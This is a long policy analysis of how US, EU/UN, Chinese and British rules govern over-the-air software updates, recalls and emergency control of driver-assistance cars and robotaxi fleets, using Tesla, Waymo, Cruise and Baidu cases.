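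That test is hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software, can detect when glare, fog or dust is impairing its view and warn the driver in time. In March 2026, after nine crashes, one of them fatal, the agency moved to an engineering analysis covering more than 3 million cars. Tesla told regulators that newer updates would have prevented three of the nine crashes, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

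Tesla's claim could help either side because it suggests that the older software fell short, but also that the recorded crashes involved software many cars no longer run. NHTSA (2026) plans to evaluate Tesla's changes to the detection system as part of the same analysis.

### The ban on disabling safety equipment

The Safety Act, the federal law behind recalls, also prohibits makers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly making inoperative any equipment installed in a car to meet a safety standard. A company is exempt if it reasonably believes that nobody will drive the car while the equipment is inoperative, except to test it during a repair. The ban does not apply to private owners working on their own cars.

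A maker would break this rule if it sent an update that it knew would switch off the rear camera, even if the owner had asked for it. Tesla's faulty camera update had much the same effect for a few seconds at a time, but Tesla apparently didn't know about the fault when it released the software. Tesla had to recall the cars because they failed the standard, but nothing in its filing suggests it broke this rule.

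However, the ban protects only equipment that a standard requires. No federal standard requires Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, so Tesla could weaken or remove either one by update without violating the ban, even if customers had paid for it. A command that stops a car from starting probably falls outside the ban too, because a car that won't start can't be driven without its safety equipment.

### The Autopilot dispute

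In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, after cars using it had struck parked emergency vehicles. In late September Tesla sent an update that helped its cars recognise such vehicles, but did not file a recall. NHTSA wrote to the company in October to ask why. The agency told Tesla that a maker must file a recall notice for any update that "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety" (Morris, 2021, *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall*). Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, reported that NHTSA asked Tesla either to file or to give its technical or legal reasons for declining.

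Smith points out that a maker doesn't have to conduct a recall to improve a system that is already reasonably safe, so Tesla could have argued that the September update was only an improvement and that the company had nothing to report. That argument would have been hard to make while NHTSA was investigating the type of crash that the update addressed. Still, makers have an incentive to describe borderline fixes as improvements, because a recall puts a defect on the public record.

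The investigation lasted more than two years, and NHTSA eventually counted 467 crashes involving Autopilot, with 54 injuries and 14 deaths (Krisher, 2024, *U.S. investigators ask Tesla why there have been 20 crashes*). Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars on 12 December 2023, after discussions that NHTSA reports in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. According to Teslarati, the update added checks on drivers who used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

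On 25 April 2024 NHTSA closed the investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update and the agency's own preliminary tests of updated cars. It adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. Krisher identifies one such part, a stronger slowdown meant to make drivers notice that Autopilot had switched off. Investigators also told Tesla they could find no difference between the attention warnings before and after the recall.

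Twenty crashes in four and a half months, among two million cars, don't prove that the remedy failed, because some crashes would happen even with a good system and NHTSA gave no mileage to compare them with. The finding about the warnings is stronger evidence, because it concerns the change Tesla had promised to make. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Krisher that Tesla had tried to get away with "the least possible remedy". He warned that other makers would do the same if NHTSA did not respond forcefully.

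NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left some later safety updates out of the recall. One aimed to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, and another to reduce collisions in high-speed turn lanes. So two and a half years after the October 2021 letter, Tesla and the agency still disagreed about which fixes need a recall.

NHTSA's inquiry appears to be still open more than two and a half years after it began, and there is no sign that Tesla has issued a second Autopilot recall. Safety experts told Krisher that the agency could seek further remedies, make Tesla limit where Autopilot works, or force Tesla to disable it until it is fixed. Forcing Tesla to disable Autopilot would bring NHTSA close to using override authority itself, although Tesla would still have to send the update and could challenge the order in court.

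Almost every car in the recall now has the December 2023 software, but NHTSA can't tell from the completion rate whether the update made drivers more attentive.

### Waymo recalls cars that it owns

Waymo owns its cars, so in a recall it doesn't have to notify customers or wait for them to install anything. If its internal Safety Board decides to conduct a recall, the company files a public report with NHTSA. This puts Waymo's description of the defect and the remedy on record, and investigators can later compare it with how the cars behave.

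An incident with a school bus gave NHTSA a reason to make that comparison. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that in September 2025 one of its cars slowed for such a bus, then drove on before the arm retracted. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November.

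A week later, the Austin school district was still asking Waymo to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off, citing 19 incidents. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Tanya Topka (2025) asked whether the company had stopped driving at those times or planned to, and whether it had a software fix, but she did not order it to stop.

Waymo filed its recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. More incidents occurred in Austin the following month, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining them. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update.

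Even if the update had improved the cars, one would expect more reports from after the fix than before it, because the recalled software was in use for about three months and nearly a year passed between the fix and the inquiry. But the incidents show that the update did not eliminate the problem. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) also describes violations that continued despite the recall.

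Waymo has also announced recalls before it had a final fix. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says it changed its maps and weather rules that day to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, while engineers were still working on the final fix. NHTSA acknowledged the restriction as an interim remedy but told Waymo to amend its report to describe the final one.

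Six Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, and seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone, or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The company began installing new software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and had updated every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June.

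The problem recurred in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. A new recall followed California's freeway ban and covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. There is no software fix yet, so the remedy for now is to keep the vehicles off freeways.

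Waymo filed another recall on the same day, for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. It had corrected that fault before filing. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) covers both recalls.

These interim remedies are changes to behaviour policy. Waymo could reduce the danger before repairing the code that misread floodwater or traffic cones, because it could keep the whole fleet away from places where the code was likely to fail. A maker that sells its cars could technically do the same, but it would be taking away something its customers use.

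### Is "recall" the wrong word?

In September 2022 Tesla recalled 1.1 million cars because their windows might close too hard on a passenger's hand or arm, and fixed them with a software download. Musk called the term "recall" "outdated & inaccurate" for what he described as a tiny software update, and said Tesla knew of no injuries. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Says NHTSA Needs To Stop Calling OTA Updates Recalls* is sympathetic to his complaint, since the word may lead owners to expect a workshop visit and may hurt a company's reputation. NHTSA's position was that manufacturers must conduct a recall whenever they repair a safety problem, even if they do it through software.

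Smith agrees with NHTSA about the law but accepts part of the complaint. He has proposed calling remote fixes "virtual recalls", and he criticises news reports that don't distinguish them from other recalls at the start. He also finds the rule that owners must be notified by post a little out of date. The camera recall supports this view, because nearly every owner had the fix months before Tesla planned to send a letter.

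A fault can be serious even if it is easy to fix. Quartz (2026) reported that in 2025 Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars that could lose power steering assistance, which makes a car harder to steer, and fixed them with a remote software update. Smith adds that a software fix for a hardware problem can create new dangers, citing Boeing's 737 MAX.

Musk's objection to the word "recall" matters less than the duties that come with it. A maker that files a recall has to describe the defect and the remedy in public, and NHTSA can then investigate whether the remedy worked. The agency did that with Autopilot and with Waymo's school-bus update, and in both cases it had good reason to doubt a fix that had reached nearly every car. Congress could rename remote recalls without weakening these duties or NHTSA's oversight. If makers could send safety fixes without reporting them, no one else would be in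 a position to check them.

Smith wrote in 2014 that a maker able to reach every car at once may have to decide within seconds whether to disable a faulty feature, limit it, or leave it on until a fix is ready, and then how much to test the fix. Recall law requires the maker to correct the defect but leaves most of those decisions to the company.

### Changes that need no recall

A maker can change how its cars behave without reporting anything to NHTSA, unless the change corrects a safety defect or a failure to meet a standard. Nobody has precisely defined the difference between a defect and an ordinary shortcoming, and Smith expects more disputes about it as updates affect more of the car's functions.

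NHTSA sometimes accepts an update without a recall. In early 2025 it began investigating a Tesla feature that lets people move a parked car with a phone app. The investigation covered nearly 2.6 million cars. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency found about 100 crashes but no injuries, and closed the case in April 2026. Tesla had changed the software before the case closed, much as it had changed Autopilot in September 2021, but this time NHTSA concluded that the crashes were mostly at low speed and the damage was minor.

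Investigations can also outlast the software that prompted them. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking in 2022 and closed it in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard.

A safety recall can cover software that works as the company intended. Tesla designed test versions of Full Self-Driving to roll slowly through some all-way stops. In early 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, it recalled nearly 54,000 cars and removed the function. The function had been on public roads for more than a year by then, and NHTSA had no power to approve or reject it before release.

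Recall law offers even less protection against changes made for commercial or political reasons. Suppose a maker barred its cars from a district, or cut their top speed for customers in a dispute with it. NHTSA could act if the change made the cars dangerous, for instance by stopping them in traffic. Otherwise it would have no defect to prove, and owners would have to rely on their contracts or other laws. The Safety Act covers only motor vehicles and their equipment, so a humanoid robot in a warehouse falls under different rules.

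## Where must a government approve an update before it is sent?

In the European Union and China, a carmaker needs a public authority's permission before it sends an update that takes a car outside the design the authority approved before sale. Britain has passed a law that makes a named company answerable for how a self-driving car drives, but the government does not plan to apply it in full until the second half of 2027. Officials do not read every update under any of these systems, and the maker usually decides first whether they need to see a change.

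### What an approval covers

To get type approval, a maker gives the authority a sample vehicle and documents describing the design. Specialists test the vehicle against each regulation that applies to it, such as those on brakes and steering. If it passes, the authority approves the type, and the maker must build every vehicle of that type to match the approved design.

Under type approval, each vehicle type has an officially approved description. A maker that wants to depart from it must ask for a new approval or for an extension, which widens the existing approval to cover the change. American makers certify their own cars, so there is no such description for an update to depart from.

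Many countries share technical rules, called the UN Regulations, under a 1958 agreement. A country that applies one of these regulations accepts the approvals that other members grant under it. A maker can therefore choose which authority to approach, and one approval can give it access to dozens of markets. The United States and China are not part of the agreement.

### How UN Regulation 156 works

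*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out the shared rules on software. It took effect in January 2021, and the EU has applied it to new designs since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. The software company itemis points out that it covers updates made by cable in a workshop as well as wireless ones.

The authority first audits the maker's software update management system, meaning its procedures for identifying, testing, recording and releasing updates. If the system is adequate, the authority issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker cannot get a car approved under the regulation without one. The authority can check the system again at any time and withdraw the certificate.

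The maker also gives each approved system a software identification number. UL Solutions, a certification company, gives the example of steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79. The number would begin with "RX79", followed by the maker's code for that version of the steering software. The maker must be able to show at any time which software versions the number stands for. An inspector can then compare the software in a car with the software the authority approved.

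Before releasing an update, the maker must work out whether it affects an approval. The maker checks whether any entry in the approval documents would have to change, whether the original test results would still hold for the updated car, and whether a changed function would otherwise affect the approval. It must also consider systems that no approval covers but that the car needs to run safely.

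If an update affects an approval, the maker needs an extension or a new approval, as Zastrow (2021) explained in slides for the carmaker Stellantis. If it doesn't, the maker records its reasoning and sends the update without asking anyone. So the maker is the first to judge whether its change affects an approval, much as it judges its own changes first under American recall law, but here an authority has examined its method in advance and can later demand the records.

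Approval is more complicated for cars already on the road, because type approval law governs new vehicles while national registration law governs registered ones. Zastrow asked governments to harmonise those national laws so that makers could send approval-relevant updates to registered cars. Later amendments address part of this problem. According to a working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a maker updating registered cars under the amended rules needs an identification number for every approval it assesses during the update. It needs no number for systems it never plans to update. In spring 2026, UN experts were still discussing how to apply these numbers across other regulations.

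Before an over-the-air update begins, the maker must tell the user what it is for, which functions it will change, how long it should take and what will not work in the meantime. Afterwards, the maker must tell the user whether it succeeded. The regulation does not give the user a general right to refuse the update.

The car must have enough power to finish the update, or to return to the old version if the update fails. If it cannot return to the old version, it must go into a safe state. If installing the update during a journey would be unsafe, the car must prevent anyone from driving it until installation ends. If an update needs a skilled person, for instance to recalibrate a sensor, the maker must ensure that one is present.

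UN Regulation 155 adds a similar audit for cybersecurity. The maker has to assess how somebody could attack its cars, defend the cars against those attacks, and keep watching for attacks after sale. The regulation's list of threats includes stolen signing keys and attacks on an update server that keep a legitimate repair from reaching cars. These rules protect the update channel from outsiders but don't limit what the maker may send through it.

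### China's filing and permit rules

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and its market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), issued a joint notice on updates. The ministry approves models for production and sale, and SAMR handles recalls. The notice took effect immediately, according to *China*, a bulletin from the testing company TÜV Rheinland.

Every update needs filing, but only some need a permit. The official explanation of the notice sorts them by what they change.

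| Update | What the maker must do |
|---|---|
| Leaves the model's main technical parameters alone | File, then send |
| Changes a main technical parameter | Get a product change permit and file, then send |
| Affects automated driving at level 3 or above, where the system does the driving | Get a permit under the rules for approving new models |
| Removes a defect or carries out a recall | Follow the recall rules, and stop making and selling the defective cars at once |

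Whether an update needs a permit depends largely on what counts as a main technical parameter, and the notice lengthened that list. *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, an account by the law firm CMS, lists new parameters covering driving assistance, parking assistance, how the car senses its surroundings, and how it communicates with the driver. A change to driver assistance that once needed only a filing may now need a permit. Makers had until 1 June 2025 to supply the new details for models already on sale.

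The rule for defects lets an urgent repair move faster than other changes. If a repair alters a main technical parameter, the maker needs a change permit before it can restart production. The official explanation does not require that permit before the maker repairs cars that customers already own. But the maker loses sales until it has dealt with the defect, so it has a reason to call the repair an ordinary improvement.

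SAMR is supposed to catch makers who do that. CMS reports that SAMR will evaluate the filings and inspect how makers carry out updates, to stop them from concealing defects or evading responsibility. SAMR can also compare the filings with crash reports. When a crash happens with driver assistance on, the maker must report it within 48 hours, or within 24 if somebody is hurt or killed.

The notice has no penalties of its own, so those in older rules apply. CMS lists fines of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan for a maker that still fails to file required information or a recall plan after being ordered to. A maker that obstructs a defect investigation can be fined up to 1 million yuan and, in severe cases, lose its licence. The smaller fines would have little effect on a large carmaker, so the power to withhold a permit or revoke a licence probably matters much more.

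SAMR had received 4,047 update filings to check by the end of 2024, according to figures state television published in March 2025. They covered 486 million vehicles, counting a car again for each update that included it. In 2024 makers carried out only 19 of 233 recalls over the air, but those 19 covered 4.07 million of the 11.24 million cars recalled.

SAMR's *General Technical Requirements for Software Update of Vehicles* (2024) is a mandatory national standard, GB 44496-2024, that has applied to newly submitted models since 1 January 2026. It resembles Regulation 156. Makers must have an update management system, assess before release whether an update affects approved functions, and keep records for at least ten years after they stop producing the model. Testers make an update fail and check that the car recovers. They also lock the doors, start an update and check that somebody inside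 can still get out.

The Chinese standard goes further than the UN regulation on consent. It requires the car to get the user's confirmation before installing anything over the air, as does the notice's technical annex. As published, neither text makes an exception for safety repairs, so an owner could refuse one.

China tightened its rules for automated driving again in March 2026, when it published a mandatory national standard for level 3 and level 4 systems (IGARR, *China*, 2026). The standard replaces a 2024 text that was only a recommendation. Assessors will test the car and examine the maker's safety case, which is its structured argument that the system is safe enough.

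*China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* (Ge, 2025) reports that SAMR has proposed further rules that would ban updates without prior filing. The draft would also forbid makers to send customers insufficiently tested software, use updates to hide defects, or let drivers switch off the system that monitors their attention. The public consultation closed in September 2025, and the regulatory tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the draft as still under consideration.

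### Britain makes one company answerable

The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024 and applies in Great Britain. It covers cars that can drive without a person watching the road, but not driver assistance that needs constant supervision. The transport secretary can authorise a car for self-driving if it can travel safely and legally on its own. The Act requires the government to write safety principles for judging this, which must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

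Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for keeping the car up to the required standard. This is probably the maker or the software developer. It must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If the car drives badly, the government can fine the company or order it to fix the problem. A person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information.

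The transport secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation, for instance if the car no longer meets the standard. A variation might, for example, stop the car from driving itself on motorways. Authorisation is closer to licensing a driver than to approving a design, since it can continue through many software changes as long as the car still drives well enough. The Act does not require approval before every update, though the detailed regulations could.

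The government was still gathering evidence for those regulations in December 2025. In June 2025 it had announced that it would apply the full Act in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for driverless taxi and bus services so that small pilots could start from spring 2026. On that timetable, no car can yet hold a full authorisation, so the transport secretary has none to withdraw.

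Type approval is a separate matter, so an update to a self-driving car could satisfy the company responsible for its driving and still need an extension of the car's type approval. The Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, gives guidance on Regulations 155 and 156 in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

### One change to how a car yields

Suppose a maker's cars wait at a pedestrian crossing until everyone has left the road. Passengers complain about the delay, so the engineers write an update that lets a car move off once the pedestrian has left its lane and is at least two metres away. The maker uses the software in two models, a family car with driver assistance and a robotaxi with no driver.

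In the United States, the maker can send the update to both models that evening, and no federal official can block it in advance. If the cars start frightening or hitting people, NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall. A state that issues robotaxi permits can also act, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

In a country that applies the UN rules, which cover this kind of driver assistance in Regulation 171, the engineers must compare the new behaviour with the approval documents. If the documents describe how the family car responds to pedestrians, or if the tests relied on the longer wait, the maker needs an extension before it can send the update, and the authority that granted the original approval can refuse it. If the maker concludes that the approval already allows a shorter wait, it can send the update,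 and the authority may not learn of it until it next inspects the records. The robotaxi needs the same assessment against its own approval.

China has different rules for the robotaxi and the family car. The robotaxi update needs a permit because it affects automated driving, and the ministry can refuse. The family car's maker checks whether the update changes any of the listed main technical parameters. If it does, the maker needs a permit first. Otherwise, the maker files with both agencies and sends the update. Each owner can still decline it on the car's screen.

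The British Act would apply only to the robotaxi. The company responsible for it would have to satisfy itself that the car still drove safely and gave way at crossings as the law requires. If the company got this wrong, the transport secretary could restrict or suspend the authorisation, but perhaps only after robotaxis had begun driving the new way on public roads. The family car's driver would remain responsible for giving way, and type approval would be the check on the car's software.

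Suppose the maker discovers that the old software sometimes fails to see people in wheelchairs and has a repair ready. The American maker can again send it that evening and report the defect afterwards. Under the UN rules, the repair may not affect the approval if it makes the car behave as the authority always thought it did. In that case, the maker need not wait. In China, the maker would follow the recall rules and stop selling the defective cars. The British company could hardly justify waiting, because it has to keep the car safe.

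### Is the check worth the delay?

If updates need prior approval, people may get hurt while a repair waits for an official. The wheelchair case suggests that this danger is limited, since the rules mostly let a maker restore a car to its approved behaviour without a new permit. The harder cases are updates that make a car safer by giving it a new ability, such as Tesla's 2021 update to help Autopilot recognise emergency vehicles. An authority could reasonably have wanted to test that update first, but cars might have hit more parked fire engines during the testing.

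Chinese figures give little sign that the 2025 notice sharply reduced updates. The number of functions that makers updated rose 36.7% that year, according to an industry body's count cited in GMT8 Press' *Sub-association* (2026). The monthly total then fell from 2,003 in January 2026 to 1,229 in February, according to ChinaEVHome's *China Auto OTA Updates Hit 1,229 in Feb as Pace Moderates* (2026), and to 774 in April. The same site attributes the April fall to makers choosing more targeted upgrades, and the totals had varied widely before. A count of new features also doesn't measure how long an urgent repair had to wait.

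Approval is most useful when a maker plans a change and declares it. An authority with the power to approve Tesla's rolling stops could have refused them at the start. But approval would probably not have caught Tesla's rear camera fault. Nobody at the company meant to delay the image, so its engineers might well have classified the update as not affecting the approved functions.

Approval can also fail when a maker lies. Volkswagen's diesel cars held European type approvals for years while their software weakened the pollution controls outside the laboratory. Researchers in the United States helped expose the cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. Regulation 156 now gives authorities version numbers and records that would make such an investigation easier, but someone still has to check those records against how the cars behave.

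A delay of some weeks seems reasonable for a deliberate change to how cars treat pedestrians, because the cars can keep driving as before while an outsider examines the new behaviour before it reaches the whole fleet at once. A delay is harder to justify for repairs, and both the UN and the Chinese rules allow for that to some extent.

A maker could halt a whole fleet without sending anything that counts as an update under these rules. SAMR's standard defines an update as a move to a new software version through an update package, including a change to configuration settings. That covers a new speed limit sent in such a package, but not a command that uses a stop function already built into the car.

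## Can public officials stop or redirect a fleet?

Officials need a different power to stop a fleet or turn it back, because the approval rules for updates don't cover those commands. In California they can order a company to move its driverless cars out of an area, or withdraw its permission to use some or all roads. They can't send commands to the fleet directly, so an order works only while the company is willing to obey and can still communicate with its cars.

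The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, announced the state's current rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The main emergency provisions took effect on 1 July and carry out a 2024 law passed after San Francisco public safety officials raised concerns about robotaxis.

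### An order to clear an area

If a gas main breaks under a city street and fire engines need room, an official can send each robotaxi company a geofencing directive, an order to get its cars out of a defined area and keep them out. The definitions in the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allow emergency dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews to send one, and the list is open-ended. They can do so only in an emergency, meaning a sudden event that threatens life, health, property or essential public services.

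Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an official can send the directive through any "commonly available communication methods," apparently including phone and email, and can identify the area by address, intersection or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The official decides how long the restriction lasts and can extend it. The rules don't limit the size of the area or the length of the restriction, and they don't require a supervisor to approve the directive.

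Two minutes leaves little time to check whether the sender is really a fire captain, so the natural time for that check is during set-up. When an official gives notice that they want to use the system, the company has 30 business days to supply what the official needs to start sending messages. A fire department that gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August.

The two-minute deadline applies to the company's command, not to the cars' departure, so a company that sends the command in time has complied even if one of its cars sits in traffic inside the area for another half hour. The DMV's announcement describes a stricter rule, under which cars inside the area must exit and no others may enter. An earlier draft of the rule was also stricter, and would have prohibited driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message let them return, as the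 edits in a California DMV (2025) draft show. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that this went beyond the 2024 law, and the department agreed.

Ignoring a directive carries no fixed fine. The DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit, depending on the circumstances. That is a serious threat to a robotaxi business, but it is a slow way to deal with a vehicle blocking a fire engine.

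Outsiders can't easily tell how often officials use these directives. Companies must regularly report crashes, mileage, system failures and stranded cars to the DMV, but the reporting rules don't require a count of geofencing messages.

### Reaching one car

Most emergencies involve one or two cars in the wrong place. To handle these, a company must keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials whenever its cars are on public roads. Someone who can see the car's situation must answer within 30 seconds. The car must also have a two-way voice device so that an officer beside it can reach the same staff just as quickly.

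The remote staff must be able to immobilise the car, let the officer move it, or make it move as the officer directs. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, reports that the DMV accepts foreign driving licences for this work, so a company can base its remote staff outside the United States.

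Police and firefighters can control a car directly only if it has an override system, which must let them immobilise or move the car. The company must also train them to use it. The DMV's announcement lists access to manual overrides among the new requirements, but the rule begins with "If" and doesn't require companies to install them.

Since July, police can also issue a notice to a driverless car for a traffic violation. During a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the Assembly's paper, the notice carries no set penalty, and police have no clear way to check that it reached the DMV.

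### Shrinking a permit

Until 2026, the California DMV could suspend or revoke a permit but had no formal power to take milder action. In August 2023, robotaxis run by Cruise, a General Motors company, were blocking emergency crews and freezing at intersections. The department didn't want to shut Cruise down, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. California's DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits after claims that the company had misrepresented what happened by pausing its video of the crash before the dragging. Cruise never got the permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

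The new rules let the department impose on any company the kind of limit that Cruise accepted voluntarily. The department can reduce the number of cars, confine them to certain places, road types, speeds, hours or weather, or require a person on board. The company can get a limit lifted by submitting data that convinces the department the company has fixed the problem.

An ordinary suspension requires 30 days' written notice. The department can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running while it investigates. The company can request a hearing within five days, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force meanwhile. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or a department employee the director appoints, so the agency that issued the order also conducts the first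 review of it.

California also requires a company to get approval before its cars drive on a new type of road, in a new area, at different hours, or more than 15 mph faster than the permit allows. The company doesn't need this approval to rewrite the software that controls braking, as long as its cars stay within those limits.

The rules also cover driverless cars that private customers own, and in some cases they in effect require the maker to disable self-driving remotely. If the DMV suspends a maker's permit, the maker must stop deploying the affected cars with self-driving enabled and tell owners why. Buyers must be told beforehand that using the car depends on the maker keeping its permit. Even with a valid permit, the maker may not let a customer's car drive itself on public roads until the car has installed the safety, legal and map updates that the maker has released.

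### Waymo loses the freeways

The DMV used its power to impose immediate limits when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. A construction-zone incident on 5 November, on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, led to the order. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day, on Interstate 280, a highway patrol officer swerved in front of a Waymo car to slow it down.

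KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's finding that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were an "imminent hazard" because its cars kept entering work zones with people and equipment in them. Waymo replied that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The similar incidents in May count against that description. The order came six days after the Route 101 incident, and the public learned of it only on 17 November.

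MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order limits Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits. Potter says Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

Waymo's own nationwide pause on driverless freeway rides affected five of its 13 operating areas, as Aguilar Prieto reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The company's cars share software, so after a public finding of imminent hazard, Waymo would have found it hard to explain why the same cars were safe on a freeway in Arizona.

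Before its cars can return to freeways, Waymo has to show that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. City rides continue in the meantime. The department has given no timetable, and the restriction appears to still be in force as of early December.

The DMV may also have had grounds to suspend Waymo's permit once the company filed its latest recall. The department can do so immediately when vehicles are under an open federal recall of their self-driving system, and Waymo's freeway recall covers its whole driverless fleet. But suspending every car would have ended city rides over a fault that mainly shows up on freeways. The milder power let the department remove only the dangerous part of the service.

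### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a large power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic signals, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the road. The Assembly's paper counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

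Waymo said that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe to go. With so many signals out at once, requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depots, and Waymo has since updated the software to handle blackouts better.

Today's rules would have solved only part of this problem. A dispatcher now has a right to an answer within 30 seconds, but someone at Waymo still has to find a way to move the car. A geofencing directive might have kept more cars from entering the worst streets, but it would have done little for a car already waiting at a dead signal for a human to reply. Sending hundreds of cars out through other dead signals could also have added to the queue of requests for human help.

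Waymo cars jammed streets again on 4 July 2026, three days after the emergency rules took effect. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state's transportation secretary for new standards. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote, according to KQED. He had to ask because only the state can restrict the permits. In January 2023, the city's transportation authority could also only ask the state's utilities commission, which licenses the paid rides, to reject Waymo's request to expand.

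### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026 more than 100 robotaxis run by Baidu, the Chinese internet company, stopped on the streets of Wuhan. Some passengers were stranded in traffic. No official had ordered the stop, and there is no sign that anyone at Baidu meant to cause it.

Wuhan's police gave the preliminary cause as a system malfunction, which could mean a fault in the cars' software, in Baidu's servers or in the network between them. Baidu doesn't appear to have published a detailed technical explanation. Press reports relied heavily on passengers' accounts and videos from the road, which are good evidence of how long people waited and where the cars stood, but not of why the cars stopped. No public evidence so far establishes that an intruder was responsible, and the police account suggests an ordinary failure.

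Robotaxi service in Wuhan was then suspended, and Chinese authorities froze new permits for driverless vehicles across the country, though they later resumed issuing them. The freeze did nothing for the people already stuck in the cars, and it held back companies whose cars had worked normally that night. There is still a case for it. If officials didn't yet know why one fleet had failed, they couldn't be sure that a rival's fleet lacked the same weakness, and pausing expansion kept the number of exposed cars from growing.

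In San Francisco, an outside event produced more requests than Waymo's staff could handle, whereas the Wuhan police pointed to a fault in the robotaxi system itself. In both outages, officials could not restart the cars without help from the company whose service was disrupted.

### Orders, permits and switches

The table compares the ways a public authority might stop a fleet, using California's rules as examples.

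| Power | Example | Who sends the command | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the company to act | Geofencing directive | The company, within two minutes | Fails if the company can't reach its cars |
| Limit or withdraw the permit | Freeway order against Waymo | The company, by changing where its cars may drive | Can't move a car that is already stuck |
| Operate a switch directly | Override in a single car, if fitted | A police officer or firefighter | Anyone who gains access can misuse it |

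An order suits a short emergency in which the company cooperates and its systems work. It lets the company's engineers decide how each car gets out, and they usually know this better than a dispatcher does. Withdrawing a permit better suits a pattern of bad driving, because the company loses revenue until it fixes the cause. If a company defied the DMV, its cars would still work, and the state would have to go to court or have police stop them one by one.

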